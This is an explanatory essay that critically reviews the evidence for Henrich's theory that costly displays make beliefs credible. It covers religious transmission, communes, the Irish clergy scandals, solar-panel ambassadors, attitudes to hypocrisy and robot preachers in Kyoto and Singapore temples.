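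In every run, leaders of the groups that survived acted on their beliefs more often than leaders of the groups that dissolved, and the difference was statistically significant in 87% of runs. The leader's charisma made a significant difference in only 8%. The result is weaker evidence for the importance of practising what one preaches than it appears, because it largely follows from the rules the researchers chose. Under those rules, a member who acted consistently drew people towards the group and one who didn't drove them away.

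Surviving groups also tended to be costlier. The researchers attribute this to the extra credibility of costly displays, which their formula includes. But the formula also shrinks the effect of every meeting, good or bad, with a member of a costly group. People may have stayed in the costliest groups simply because meetings there had little effect on them. The researchers did not test the simulation against data on real groups.

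### Competition between groups

A town that spends money on useless tofu is poorer than a town that doesn't. Henrich accepts that groups stuck with a practice that has only costs should tend to lose out over the long run, so the model alone can't explain why costly rites are so common. He argues that some costly practices help the group, and that competition between groups spreads them.

A practice could help the group directly, as giving alms to the poor does. It could also consist of punishing people who cheat the group. People usually prefer to leave punishment to others, but here the belief already motivates them to do it. Or the practice could be useless in itself, like scarring the skin, but strengthen a belief that makes people nurse the sick during a plague or charge at an enemy. A group with any of these practices could conquer its neighbours, outgrow them, or do well enough that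 its neighbours copy it.

Biologists have good reasons to distrust arguments of this kind. Suppose a gene makes animals sacrifice themselves for their group. Groups with many such animals may do better, but within each group the selfish animals leave more offspring. Migration also mixes the groups until they are so similar that selection between them has little effect.

Henrich replies that culture differs because a group can have more than one stable state. In a town where everyone believes and practises, sceptics don't gain ground, so nothing inside the town undermines the practice while the town competes with others. Newcomers tend to adopt local ways, which keeps groups different despite migration. People also copy each other imperfectly and change their habits much faster than genes change, so groups reach more of the possible states.

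He concedes that too much migration can still destroy a stable state, and his equations suggest the limits. With the values in the table, a fully converted town could absorb a single influx of sceptics making up just under half of its new population. But if newcomers who neither believe nor practise replaced 0.3% of the population at every step, the town would eventually lose both the belief and the practice. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, but if learners had one influential meeting a week, newcomers would be replacing about 15% of the town each year.

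Another objection is that group competition is too slow. Henrich cites an estimate from New Guinea that change by conquest takes 500 to 1,000 years. Copying a successful neighbour can be much quicker. Henrich describes how, in 1971, the senior men of Irakia, a New Guinea village, met to discuss how to raise more pigs, which the village needed for alliances, debts and prestige. A respected clan leader proposed copying the Fore, a nearby people known for their pigs. The villagers agreed to sing, dance and play flutes for their pigs, as the Fore did, to make the pigs grow. They also agreed to plant more sweet potatoes for feed and to stop killing pigs that broke into gardens. Pig production rose at first, but nobody recorded what happened later.

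The case shows that a whole village can copy a successful group within months. It is weaker evidence that displays persuaded anyone. The men of Irakia were impressed by the Fore's results, and they would have had reason to copy the Fore even without the dancing for pigs. The sweet potatoes may also explain the whole increase.

The spread of Islam among the Orma, herders in Kenya, fits the theory better. In the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's account, which Henrich cites, Muslim converts fasted, gave up alcohol and pork, and shared rules of exchange that made it easier to trade on credit. Henrich infers that the Orma saw successful people making these sacrifices and adopted their beliefs along with their institutions. But access to credit would have been a good reason to convert whether or not the fasting convinced anyone, and the account doesn't separate the two explanations.

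Sceptics could argue more generally that people adopt costly rites after weighing the costs and benefits for themselves, so selection between groups isn't needed to explain them. Henrich answers that New Guinea's peoples copied particular rites in detail from more successful neighbours, sometimes paying pigs and salt for instruction. This is good evidence that they didn't each invent the rites independently, but it doesn't rule out a calculation, since someone who expected a rite to be worth the price would also pay a neighbour to teach it. Religious communes that demanded more of their members survived longer, which fits Henrich's account but also fits signalling theory.

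Even if competition between groups works as Henrich proposes, it favours beliefs that help a group win, which may include hatred of outsiders and need not be true. People sometimes give up a false belief when they can check its predictions. Henrich mentions that various groups have believed that faith or a ritual would protect them from bullets, and that these beliefs have tended not to last.

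## Does seeing religious commitment make people believe?

Researchers have found in dozens of countries that adults who saw their parents practise a religion are more likely to believe in God than adults who didn't. It is much less certain that seeing the practice causes their belief, because parents who go to church every week tend to do many other things that could make a child religious.

In Henrich's theory, displays work through second-order beliefs, so a boy who sees his mother fast has to conclude that she believes in God before her fasting can persuade him. Most studies measure what the parents did and what the child went on to believe, but not what the child concluded about the parents' beliefs.

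### What parents did and what their children believe

In 2017, Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester published a questionnaire on how much religious practice people saw while growing up. Ishii and Watanabe (2024), in *Cultural transmission and religious belief*, quote one of its items: "To what extent did your caregiver(s) attend religious services or meetings?" Lanman and Buhrmester gave the questionnaire to two groups of Americans. People who remembered seeing more religious practice were more likely to believe in God and rated themselves as more religious.

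Devout parents usually talk about God as well as go to church, so Lanman and Buhrmester also asked how much the important people in each participant's childhood had talked about religion and taught it. Displays still predicted belief after they adjusted for this. If two children hear equally often that God exists, the one who also sees his parents go to services is more likely to believe as an adult. Henrich's theory predicts this, but it is a little surprising, because parents seldom have a reason to deceive their children about God.

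Some of the items require respondents to judge their caregivers as well as remember them. *Mentalizing skills do not differentiate believers from non-believers* (Maij, van Harreveld and colleagues, 2017) quotes one: "Overall, to what extent did your caregiver(s) act as good religious role models?" A woman who has lost her faith might rate her parents lower than her brother who has kept his, so the answer partly reflects how religious the respondent is now. Lanman also told PsyPost that the claim is only about probabilities, since some people see many displays and reject God while others see hardly any and believe.

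Maij and colleagues wanted to compare displays with a rival explanation, that people believe in gods because they are good at working out what others think and intend, which makes it easy to imagine an invisible mind. Their five studies had over 67,000 participants, but nearly all of them answered questions relevant only to the rival explanation. Maij and colleagues tested remembered displays as a predictor in only two studies, one of 588 Dutch people who had come to a popular science magazine's website to take an autism test, and one of 797 Americans recruited online.

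Each extra point on the seven-point displays scale multiplied the odds of being religious by 1.46 among the Americans. Someone with an even chance of being religious would therefore have a 76% chance with a score three points higher. In the Dutch study the figure was 1.51 for an 18-year-old and lower for older people. Displays alone accounted for roughly 10% of the variation in each country, much more than skill at reading minds, which accounted for about 3% in America and almost none in the Netherlands. Most of the difference between religious and non-religious people was still unexplained.

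Belief was also only part of the outcome that these two studies predicted. Maij and colleagues classed people as religious based on how religious they considered themselves and how often they prayed and attended services. Children of churchgoers may keep going to church out of habit, which would contribute to the result even if they had doubts about God.

Gervais and colleagues (2021) compared several explanations of disbelief in a representative sample of Americans. Turpin and Willard (2022) report in *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* that having seen few displays of religious commitment in childhood was the strongest predictor, ahead of thinking style and how secure people's lives were. They also cite a comparison of Czechs and Slovaks, who have similar cultures but differ greatly in how many believe in God. Differences in the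 displays they remembered from childhood explained part of the gap.

Being the strongest predictor means less than it sounds. Answers to questions about the parents' religion are bound to be closely related to the child's religion. A short reasoning test measures something much less directly related to religion, and measures it imprecisely, so it would probably predict belief less well even if reasoning strongly influenced belief.

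The widest evidence comes from Ishii and Watanabe, who used a survey from 43 countries or regions. Respondents reported how often each parent attended religious services when the respondent was a child. Ishii and Watanabe counted attendance at least once a week as a display, and anyone who believed in God at least some of the time as a believer. The table shows how much each parent's weekly attendance multiplied the odds of belief.

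| Respondents born | Number of people | Mother attended weekly | Father attended weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1970 | 9,433 | 2.11 | 1.97 |
| 1971–1981 | 8,900 | 1.81 | 2.89 |
| 1981–1990 | 7,632 | 2.94 | 1.83 |

These associations are large. Among men born between 1971 and 1981 in a typical country, an estimated 57% believed in God if neither parent attended services weekly, compared with 87% if both did. The figures don't show that one parent generally matters more, since the association is stronger for fathers in one generation and for mothers in another.

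Ishii and Watanabe also looked at the wider community, which matters in Henrich's model because learners in it can meet anyone. For each country, they calculated the share of older people who took part every week in religious activities other than services. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a younger person believed were about twice as high. In all three generations, a mother's attendance also made less difference to how religious people considered themselves in countries where more of the older people were active. Perhaps a child who sees many other people practising their religion learns little more from seeing his mother do so. But whatever kept the older people religious, such as poverty or religious schools, may have influenced the younger people too.

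The theory may also fit some cultures better than others. In Japan, many people make offerings to their ancestors although their traditions put little emphasis on believing that the ancestors exist, so there may be no stated belief for the offerings to make more credible.

### Could a devout home explain the whole association?

Ishii and Watanabe adjusted for the respondent's sex but had no measure of what the parents believed or taught. To see how much difference this could make, suppose there are 1,000 devout homes and 1,000 lukewarm ones, and that seeing parents go to church has no effect on children. In the devout homes, 80% of the parents attend weekly and 80% of the children grow up to believe, whether or not their own parents attend. In the lukewarm homes, 20% of the parents attend weekly and 40% of the children grow up to believe.

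A researcher who can't tell the two kinds of home apart will find that 72% of the weekly attenders' children believe, compared with 48% of the other children. The odds of belief are 2.8 times as high for the attenders' children, close to the largest figures in the table, even though attendance had no effect. Lanman and Buhrmester's adjustment for religious teaching reduces this problem but can't remove it, because people remember their parents' teaching imperfectly and a devout home involves more than teaching.

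Memory is also a problem, because believers may remember their childhoods as more religious than they were, and atheists as less religious. Lang, Palíšek and Chvaja (2026), in *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, avoid this by using an American survey that followed the same people for about a decade. The survey began in 2002 with 3,370 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and recorded from the start how often their parents took part in religious rituals. Lang and colleagues analysed 2,832 of the teenagers, leaving out non-Christians and those who already said they didn't believe in God.

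Teenagers whose parents took part in religious rituals more often were more likely to believe in God later. The study was mainly about family income, but parents' participation in rituals predicted belief more strongly than income did. About 5% of the teenagers from poorer families had stopped believing by ages 23 to 28, compared with about 11% of those from richer families.

Lang and colleagues say that the result strongly supports Henrich's theory, but they urge caution. They designed the study to examine income and did not control for other things that could make both the parents practise and the children believe. A third of the original teenagers had dropped out by the last round, so the researchers had to estimate many of the missing answers statistically. Because they left out teenagers who had already stopped believing, the study is about who keeps a belief and provides little evidence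 about how children acquire one.

Lanman argues that religion declines in rich countries because people perform fewer religious acts when their lives are safe, so their children see fewer displays and believe less. If this fully explained the decline, income should stop predicting belief once researchers adjust for the parents' rituals. Lang and colleagues made this adjustment, and income still predicted loss of belief, though fairly weakly.

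Following people over time doesn't rule out a genetic explanation. Maij and colleagues suggest that the same genes could incline parents to practise a religion and make their children receptive to it. Adopted children would provide a good test, because they see their adoptive parents' displays without inheriting their genes.

Social pressure is just as hard to rule out. A 15-year-old whose parents go to church every Sunday probably has to go too, and he may lose friends he has made there if he says he is an atheist. *Predicting age of atheism*, by Langston, Speed and Coleman, found that among atheists who used to believe, those who had seen more displays as children had given up their religion at a later age. Perhaps the displays made their belief more durable. But a teenager in a practising home may also wait until he has moved out to admit, even to himself, that he has stopped believing.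 If parents go to church under similar pressure, their attendance also tells their children less about what they believe.

Researchers have found a strong association between parents' religious practice and their children's belief, using different questions and in different countries, and faulty memory can't fully explain it. Parents' practice probably has some effect of its own, since children pick up so much else from watching their parents. But researchers can't randomly assign children to churchgoing parents, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect is. It is also unclear whether children are judging their parents' sincerity or just acquiring a habit.

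### What a shaman's taboos show

Singh and Henrich studied how people in Mentawai, Indonesia, judge shamans who keep taboos, a step that the surveys don't measure. These shamans are healers who must never eat certain animals, and who must also give up sex and some foods during their initiation and when they perform healing ceremonies. Singh and Henrich described imaginary shamans to Mentawai people and asked how a shaman who kept the taboos would compare with one who didn't.

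People thought the self-denying shaman believed more sincerely in the religious rules, as Henrich's theory predicts, and was more cooperative, as the signalling account predicts. They also thought he was less like an ordinary human being and had greater supernatural power. Neither theory predicts this third inference, which may matter most to someone choosing a healer.

So people infer belief from sacrifice, at least when a researcher asks them. Their answers may partly reflect that people generally think well of someone who follows the rules, since the obedient shaman did better on everything. Singh and Henrich asked about the shaman's beliefs and qualities, so the answers don't show whether a shaman's sacrifice strengthens anyone else's belief in the spirits.

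The inference from a shaman's obedience to his belief may also be wrong. If patients prefer a shaman who keeps the taboos, a man who privately thinks they are nonsense has a good reason to keep them, at least in public. By the separating condition, his obedience is good evidence of belief only if the taboos are too burdensome to keep for reputation alone.

### Why did strict religious communes last longer?

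A commune has to get its members to work even though each of them could leave the work to the others. Sosis and Bressler (2003) collected records on 83 communes in nineteenth-century America and counted the sacrifices each one required, such as giving up meat or alcohol. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer, but the number made no clear difference in secular communes.

Sosis and Bressler were testing the signalling theory, and their religious results fit it well. Strict rules, like an unpleasant initiation, keep out people who only want a few months of free meals, so the members who remain can trust each other.

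Henrich disputes the view that strict rules work by deterring freeloaders. The main difficulty for this view is the secular communes. If it were right, a rule against meat should deter freeloaders from a socialist commune too, since giving up meat is as much of a sacrifice for a socialist as for a Christian. Henrich argues that when members of a religious commune see each other obey the rules, they become surer that God is watching, which makes them less likely to shirk work. Secular communes have no such belief for the rules to strengthen.

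This objection is good but not decisive. Secular communes had beliefs too, for instance that sharing property would make everyone better off, and Henrich's theory implies that sacrifices should have made those beliefs more credible as well. One reply is that members could see for themselves whether they were better off, and sacrifices would not keep the belief credible if the commune was visibly poor. A defender of signalling can use the same fact to argue that even people who were committed when they joined may be unwilling to keep making sacrifices for a commune whose promises have failed.

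Survival may also lead to more rules, since a commune that lasts 50 years has more time to add them than one that collapses after two. Or a forceful founder might both impose strict rules and hold the group together by other means.

On the signalling account, strict rules work by changing who joins and who leaves, while Henrich thinks they also change what members believe after joining. Neither side has the evidence to settle this. A historian would need diaries or letters from the same members over many years, from both strict and lenient communes.

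### When the clergy break their own rules

Since the early 1990s, the Irish public has learned that Catholic priests abused children and that the Church covered it up. The Church had long told people how to behave sexually, so the abuse was also an extreme case of hypocrisy. In Henrich's terms, it was a credibility-undermining display, because a priest who feared God's judgement would presumably not have abused children.

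Turpin, Andersen and Lanman (2018), in *CREDs, CRUDs, and Catholic Scandals*, tested whether reading about such behaviour changes what Catholics believe. Unlike the surveys, the study assigned people to groups at random. The researchers recruited 185 Irish Catholics over 30 and told them the study was about emotion and memory for news. One group read an article about a priest who died for others, another read about an unrepentant abuser and a complicit institution, and a third read about cookery. All then answered questions about their religious beliefs, their Catholic identity and their attitude to the Church's teaching.

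The articles had no statistically significant effect on any of these. Turpin and colleagues also used a test that is harder to fake, which measures how quickly people sort words such as "God" and "Heaven" together with words meaning "real" or "imaginary". People who had read about the martyr associated religion with "real" slightly more than those who had read about cooking. This difference would have been significant if it had been the only test. But the article about abuse had nearly as large an effect in the same direction, and the theory predicts the opposite, so the most likely explanation is chance.

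By contrast, the displays that participants remembered from their childhoods predicted their answers to all three sets of questions. Turpin and colleagues suggest that displays may shape belief slowly while people are growing up, and that seeing one more makes no difference to an adult. This would reconcile the experiment with the surveys. Another possible explanation is that displays have little effect at any age, and the survey results are due to other aspects of growing up in a devout home.

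The experiment was too weak a test to distinguish between these. With about 60 people in each group, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than half a standard deviation, and a single article is unlikely to have an effect that large. The participants had also remained Catholic after hearing about the scandals for over 20 years, so anyone the news could easily drive away had probably already left. Brief prompts also have a poor record in this field. Van Elk (2022), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, describes an earlier experiment in which prompting people to think analytically appeared to weaken their religious belief, and a larger replication that found no such effect.

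In 2017 Turpin and Willard surveyed 247 Irish adults whose parents had them baptised as Catholics, including some who had since left the Church. They grouped respondents by whether they still called themselves Catholic and whether they accepted the Church's teaching. They also asked them to estimate what percentage of priests had abused children, and treated the estimate as a measure of contempt for the Church.

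| | Catholics who accept Church teaching | Catholics who reject it | Ex-Catholics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 97 | 60 | 90 |
| Parents' displays, from 1 to 7 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Average estimate of priests who have abused children | 20% | 36% | 40% |
| Believe in God | 99% | 100% | 23% |

Both groups that rejected the Church's teaching thought abuse was far more common than the accepting Catholics did. The people who had left altogether stood out because they had seen fewer displays from their parents. The Catholics who rejected the teaching had also seen slightly fewer displays than those who accepted it, but with only 60 people in the group, this difference was not statistically clear.

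Turpin and Willard conclude that being told about religion is not enough to make people religious if they don't see it practised at home. That seems right, since nearly all the participants who answered a question about schooling had been to Catholic schools, and many of them became atheists. But with almost nobody from other schools to compare them with, the survey can't show how much the teaching affected their beliefs.

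Turpin and Willard also report that contempt for priests didn't predict whether people believed in God. They compared people within each group, which could hide a real effect. If the scandals made some people leave the Church and stop believing, most of that effect would appear as a difference between the groups. The table supports their conclusion better. Catholics who rejected the teaching had nearly as low an opinion of priests as the ex-Catholics did, yet all of them still believed in God.

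The survey took place long after most of these people had made up their minds, so some may think badly of priests because they left, rather than the reverse. The share of people with no religion in the Irish census rose from 4% in 2002 to 10% in 2016, but by then Ireland had also become rich and many people had stopped going to Mass, so the scandals are only one of several possible causes.

Still, the pattern makes sense if people consider whose behaviour is evidence for which belief. A priest who abuses children gives his parishioners a strong reason to doubt that he believes what he preaches and to stop taking moral instruction from his Church. But someone who learned about God from a grandmother who prayed every night has no new reason to doubt her sincerity.

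## Do advocates persuade more when they follow their own advice?

Experiments outside religion can test more directly whether displays persuade people, because researchers can randomly assign adults to eat a snack in front of a toddler, but not parents to go to church. Henrich drew on several such experiments that psychologists ran in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Children who watch others eat and give

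Harper and Sanders ran the 1975 food experiment in the children's own homes. Henrich reports that 25% of the children tried a food when an adult only offered it, and 75% tried it when the adult ate some too. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, a systematic review, lists the sample as 80 children aged 14 to 48 months. The sample is small, but such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The children, especially the youngest, also accepted food more often from their mothers than from a visitor.

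A toddler may eat because the adult seems to think the food is good, or just because eating together is sociable. The same review describes an experiment where 54 children ate snacks in groups of three and in groups of nine. When the snack lasted longer than about 11 minutes, they ate about 30% more in the larger group. Seeing two other children eat a snack is already ample evidence that it is safe, so they probably ate more because of the company.

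Adults who eat a food themselves don't always persuade children to eat it. In a preschool study from the 1990s, a teacher's example worked no better than just serving a new food, but offering the children a choice or a dessert did work. *Relationship between eating behaviors and physical activity of preschoolers and their peers*, another review, reports that even enthusiastic teachers had no effect if other children set a competing example. It also describes a trial in which teachers trained some preschoolers to eat new foods at lunch in front of the others. Girls were better than boys at getting their classmates to eat, but the researchers found no clear difference in what the classmates liked a month later.

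One explanation is that preschool children already assume lunch is safe and want to know whether it tastes nice. A teacher will smile as she eats her broccoli whether she likes it or not, because that is part of her job, so her smile has a diagnostic ratio close to 1. A classmate has less reason to pretend, and his tastes are probably closer to the other children's.

The experiments on charity separated words from deeds more carefully. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (1968), 91 children played a bowling game and won gift certificates. Each child watched a demonstrator either donate certificates to the needy or refuse to, and heard the same person preach charity, preach greed or talk about something neutral. The children could then donate while alone. More of them gave if the demonstrator had given, but the preaching made no difference.

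Henrich's theory makes the more specific prediction that praising charity and giving should together persuade more than giving alone, because giving makes the praise credible. It also predicts that a demonstrator who praises charity but keeps everything should persuade less than one who keeps everything without comment. But contradictions between words and deeds had no effect on whether the children gave. They seem to have copied what they saw without considering what the demonstrator believed. The demonstrator's behaviour affected how many children gave but made no clear difference to how much they gave.

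Talking to children about charity seems to influence them more than setting an example. IU Lilly Family School of Philanthropy's *Women Give 2013* compared American parents who talked to their children about charity with parents who gave to charity themselves. The NonProfit Times reports that children whose parents talked about giving were 20% more likely to give, and that the parents' own giving did not appear to be as effective on its own. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because the study counted any giving by the parents, including donations their children may not have known about. Parents who talk about charity may also mention their own donations. And since researchers didn't choose which parents would talk, those who did may have differed in other ways.

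Henrich also cites a 1966 experiment by Walster and colleagues that involved no displays. People read arguments about how much power the courts should have, and speakers persuaded them more when arguing against their own interest. A convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he called for weaker courts but persuasive when he called for stronger ones. A criminal has little reason to ask for stronger courts unless he believes in them, so readers could infer his belief from his words alone.

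### Volunteers who bought solar panels

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues ran a much larger test, with adults and real money, in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018). A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it, such as clean air. Campaigners often promote public goods by telling people that most of their neighbours already contribute, or by making it embarrassing not to. Neither works for something hardly anyone does, such as installing solar panels, which only about 0.3% of American households had at the time. Kraft-Todd and colleagues tested whether an advocate could do better by setting an example.

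One study examined Solarize CT, a campaign that ran in Connecticut between 2012 and 2015. Residents of participating towns could buy solar panels at a group price for a limited time. Each town had a volunteer "solar ambassador" who organised events and encouraged people to sign up. The campaign recruited ambassadors mainly among local officials and members of energy committees, because they knew a lot of people. It didn't require ambassadors to buy panels, and according to The Daily Beast's *The secret to making green tech like solar panels go mainstream*, only 19 of the 58 (32.7%) installed them through the campaign.

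Ambassadors who installed panels recruited 62.8% more residents than those who didn't. In a near-final draft of the article, which covered 56 towns, the difference was only 38%, so its size is rather uncertain.

Buying panels is a credibility-enhancing display. With the subsidies then available, most buyers would start saving money after a few years, but someone who privately thought the panels were a waste of money would expect to lose thousands of dollars.

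But the comparison alone doesn't show that the display persuaded anyone. The keenest ambassadors may have been more likely both to buy panels and to spend their evenings knocking on doors. Or some towns may have had a better installation company, which would have attracted both ambassadors and other residents as customers.

### What a shaded roof can show

Kraft-Todd and colleagues dealt with this problem by looking at the ambassadors' own roofs. Some roofs are too shaded for solar panels or have the wrong structure, which has nothing to do with how keen the owner is. Economists call such a feature an *instrument*, meaning that it affects whether someone takes an action but should have no other connection to the result.

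In the draft, ambassadors with suitable roofs were 60 percentage points more likely to install panels. The analysis implies that their towns had about 16 more installations than the towns of ambassadors with unsuitable roofs. If that difference is entirely due to more of these ambassadors installing panels, each ambassador who installed led to about 27 further installations (16/0.6). The 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 44. An ordinary comparison of ambassadors with and without panels gave 19, so there is no sign that keenness had inflated the original result.

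An ambassador with a shaded roof may live in a wooded town, where his neighbours' roofs are shaded too. The researchers partly addressed this problem by adjusting the ordinary comparison for the number of suitable homes in each town, and the ambassadors who installed panels still did better.

However, using sunny roofs as an instrument can't show why installing panels helped. An ambassador who has installed panels knows how long it takes and what the paperwork is like, so he can answer his neighbours' questions. The instrument doesn't remove this advantage, contrary to what the draft suggests, because an ambassador who installs panels because his roof is sunny gains the same experience. Neighbours can also see the panels from the street, which may remind them of the campaign whatever they think of his sincerity.

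An ambassador with a shaded roof also has a good excuse for not installing solar panels. Neighbours who know about the shade have little reason to think he doubts the panels, but he can't prove that he believes in them by installing his own.

### The ambassador who was overheard

Kraft-Todd and colleagues then ran three survey experiments with 1,805 people recruited online, about half of whom owned or had owned a home. In Experiment 1, 200 people read about Solarize and an appeal from an ambassador who either had or hadn't installed panels. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to install panels themselves. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels and 3.97 if he hadn't. The ambassador made the same appeal in both cases, so practical knowledge can't explain the difference.

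Participants also rated 12 statements about what the ambassador believed, such as whether he thought the programme had benefits. These ratings statistically accounted for 97% of the effect. This result is inconclusive, because people who already liked the idea of solar panels may have assumed that the ambassador liked them too.

Experiment 2 avoided this weakness by changing what participants knew about the ambassador's beliefs. The 399 participants learned that someone had accidentally overheard him talking in confidence about solar panels. Half read that he had praised the panels, and half that he had said they weren't beneficial. The researchers also varied whether he had installed any.

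| Average likelihood of installing, from 1 to 7 | Ambassador privately believes in solar | Ambassador privately doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| He installed panels | about 5.5 | 2.46 |
| He did not install panels | 4.89 | about 2.3 |

Kraft-Todd and colleagues report the two exact figures, and the other two are approximations from their overall averages. An ambassador without solar panels who privately believed in them was far more persuasive than one who had panels but privately doubted them. The ambassador's private opinion changed the average answer by 2.8 points. Whether he had panels changed it by only 0.4 points, compared with 1.09 in Experiment 1.

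So participants cared about the panels mainly as evidence of what the ambassador believed, and the panels mattered much less when they had better evidence. An AI system's costly signals might also matter less if researchers could find out directly what it believes. Kraft-Todd and colleagues estimate, by comparing the two experiments, that second-order beliefs explain 59% of the effect of installing panels. This estimate is much lower than the 97% from Experiment 1 but more trustworthy, because the researchers randomly assigned what participants learned about the ambassador's beliefs.

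The overheard remark is only talk, but it is convincing because the ambassador doesn't know that anyone is listening and so has no reason to mislead them. Outside an experiment, an advocate who realised that people trust such remarks could arrange to be overheard. The researchers told participants that the remark was overheard by accident. Real neighbours would have to judge that for themselves, and a roof covered in panels is harder to fake than an overheard remark.

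Kraft-Todd and colleagues argue that the result also rules out two other explanations. One is that people ignore ambassadors without panels because they dislike hypocrites, and the other is that an ambassador's panels make solar power seem more common. If either were true, they argue, the ambassador with panels should have been more persuasive whatever he said in private.

This is convincing about how common solar power seems, but less so about dislike. The ambassador who bought panels and privately doubted them still told the public they were worthwhile. Participants may have thought him a liar, which is at least as bad as being a hypocrite, and some may have rejected his advice for that reason. To test this, researchers could add an ambassador who privately doubts the panels and never recommends them in public. If his doubts put people off the panels just as much, dislike of dishonesty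 can't be the main explanation.

Experiment 3 used four behaviours that people in an earlier survey considered even less normal than installing solar panels: wearing a mask in public when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable plants, paying to offset the carbon from flights, and buying only second-hand goods. Ambassadors who followed their own advice were again more persuasive to the 1,206 participants. The effect was about 0.33 standard deviations, less than half its size in Experiment 1, and didn't vary clearly between the four behaviours. The study predates the Covid pandemic, so the result for masks might be different now.

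All three experiments measured what people said they would do, and average answers of 4 or 5 out of 7 are too high to be a realistic forecast when 0.3% of households have panels. The Connecticut campaign led to real purchases, but its results don't isolate the effect of the ambassadors' sincerity. Each kind of evidence makes up for some of the other's weakness, so following one's own advice probably helps, and probably does so largely by showing that the advocate believes in it.

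David Rand, one of the researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *Leading by example helps to spread social innovations* (2018) that "the best way to convince people to do something is to do it yourself." That claim is somewhat stronger than the study supports, because the study didn't compare the ambassadors' example with other methods, such as a lower price, and in Experiment 2 the ambassador's private opinion mattered more than whether he had panels.

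It is also unclear which belief persuaded people. The researchers' 12 statements covered benefits to both the ambassador and society. A neighbour who saw panels on his roof might conclude that he cared about the climate, or only that he expected lower electricity bills. A later study of solar campaigns, *Field experimental evidence shows that self-interest attracts more sunlight* (2020), found that appeals to self-interest worked better than appeals to the common good. If the same is true of displays, an ambassador's panels may have persuaded people mostly by showing that he thought they would pay for themselves.

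### Why do people dislike hypocrites?

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan and colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites more for falsely signalling that they behave well than for breaking their own rules. When a man condemns people who waste energy, his listeners infer that he doesn't waste it himself. If they find out that he does, they resent him for misleading them.

Their experiments support this. People took condemnation of bad behaviour as better evidence of good conduct than a direct claim to behave well. They also judged a hypocrite more harshly than someone who had simply lied about his own behaviour. But they did not think badly of someone who condemned a practice and admitted to it ("It's wrong to waste energy, but I sometimes do it anyway"), even though his behaviour contradicted his values just as much. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't make them judge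 a hypocrite less harshly.

People treat condemnation as evidence of a speaker's sincerity, even though condemning others is easy. One reason could be that it endangers the reputations only of speakers who do what they condemn. That risk exists only if other people can find out how the speaker behaves, so a preacher who hides his private life well can sound as sincere as an honest one.

Jordan and colleagues measured what people thought of hypocrites, not whether the hypocrites persuaded them. A solar ambassador who admits that he has no panels should avoid most of the dislike that hypocrites attract. But his neighbours may still wonder why he hasn't bought any, and unless he has a good reason, such as a shaded roof, his honesty won't make them much more likely to buy panels themselves.

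Climate researchers who advise people to save energy can publicly contradict their own advice, because many of them fly to conferences. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that people considered a climate researcher less credible, and were less inclined to follow his advice to save energy, after reading that he had a large carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues (2019) found that a large footprint also reduced support for the public policies the researcher recommended.

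How reasonable this is depends on what the researcher is claiming. His flights are very weak evidence about whether the planet is warming, because he and thousands of others have published measurements that anyone can check. They are better evidence about his advice. If he tells people that they can easily cut their energy use and hasn't cut his own, either he doesn't think doing so matters much or it isn't as easy as he says.

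It seems less fair to hold his flights against a policy such as a carbon tax. A sincere supporter could keep flying until the tax takes effect without being inconsistent, since one person's flights make almost no difference to the climate and giving them up might harm his work. If sincere supporters fly nearly as often as insincere ones, flying has a diagnostic ratio close to 1. But voters may also wonder how much the tax would disrupt their lives, and an expert who can't bring himself to fly less gives them some reason to worry.

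The 2019 study also found that a researcher who had cut his footprint recovered much of his lost credibility. This makes sense if the audience was judging what he believes now. Giving up flying, for example, doesn't undo his past emissions, but it shows that he takes his own advice seriously.

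## Do people find a machine less credible because it gives nothing up?

A robot that preaches in a temple has no comforts to give up, so it can't gain credibility the way a climate researcher can by flying less. If people learn more readily from those who make sacrifices for their beliefs, they should learn less from a robot than from a priest who preaches the same sermon.

Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*. They argue that people see robots as having less of a mind than humans, which makes a robot preacher less credible. People won't think a robot sincerely believes in a god if they think it can't hold beliefs, or that it gives anything up by being celibate if they think it can't feel.

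### Robot preachers in two temples

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, began using a robot preacher called Mindar in 2019. It is an adult-sized android in the form of Kannon, the deity of mercy, and delivers a 25-minute sermon based on a scripture called the Heart Sutra. Human priests preach in a building next door. Jackson and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors as they left one building or the other, paid each of them 1,000 yen (about $8) and invited them to donate any of it to the temple.

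Visitors rated the priest's credibility at 3.51 on average and Mindar's at 3.12, on a scale from 1 to 5. After hearing a priest, 80% of visitors donated something, compared with 68% after hearing Mindar.

But the two groups differed from the start. Only 39% of the people who heard Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who heard a priest. The difference in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but the groups may have differed in other ways. They also heard different sermons. Mindar's had a fixed script and special effects, and visitors may have found it less moving.

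All the visitors rated both preachers, including the one they hadn't heard, so the researchers could compare the gap in donations among visitors with different opinions. The gap was large among visitors who thought highly of human priests and nearly absent among those who didn't, which fits the theory. But if people gave less because they doubted the robot, the gap should have been smaller among visitors who found Mindar more credible, and it wasn't. Perhaps a good priest makes people more generous than usual and a robot has little effect either way.

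The second study ran for two weeks at a Taoist temple in Singapore, where a robot preached on some days and a human on others, in random order. Both gave the same short sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. Among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot rated the preacher's credibility 1.15 points lower on the five-point scale. They also donated less of the five Singapore dollars they were paid for taking part and were less likely to agree to hand out flyers for the temple.

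This is a better test, but the researchers randomised days rather than people, and in two weeks they had at most 14 days to assign. If a generous family came on a day with a human preacher, all of its donations would count in his favour. The analysis treats visitors as if each had been randomly assigned separately, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

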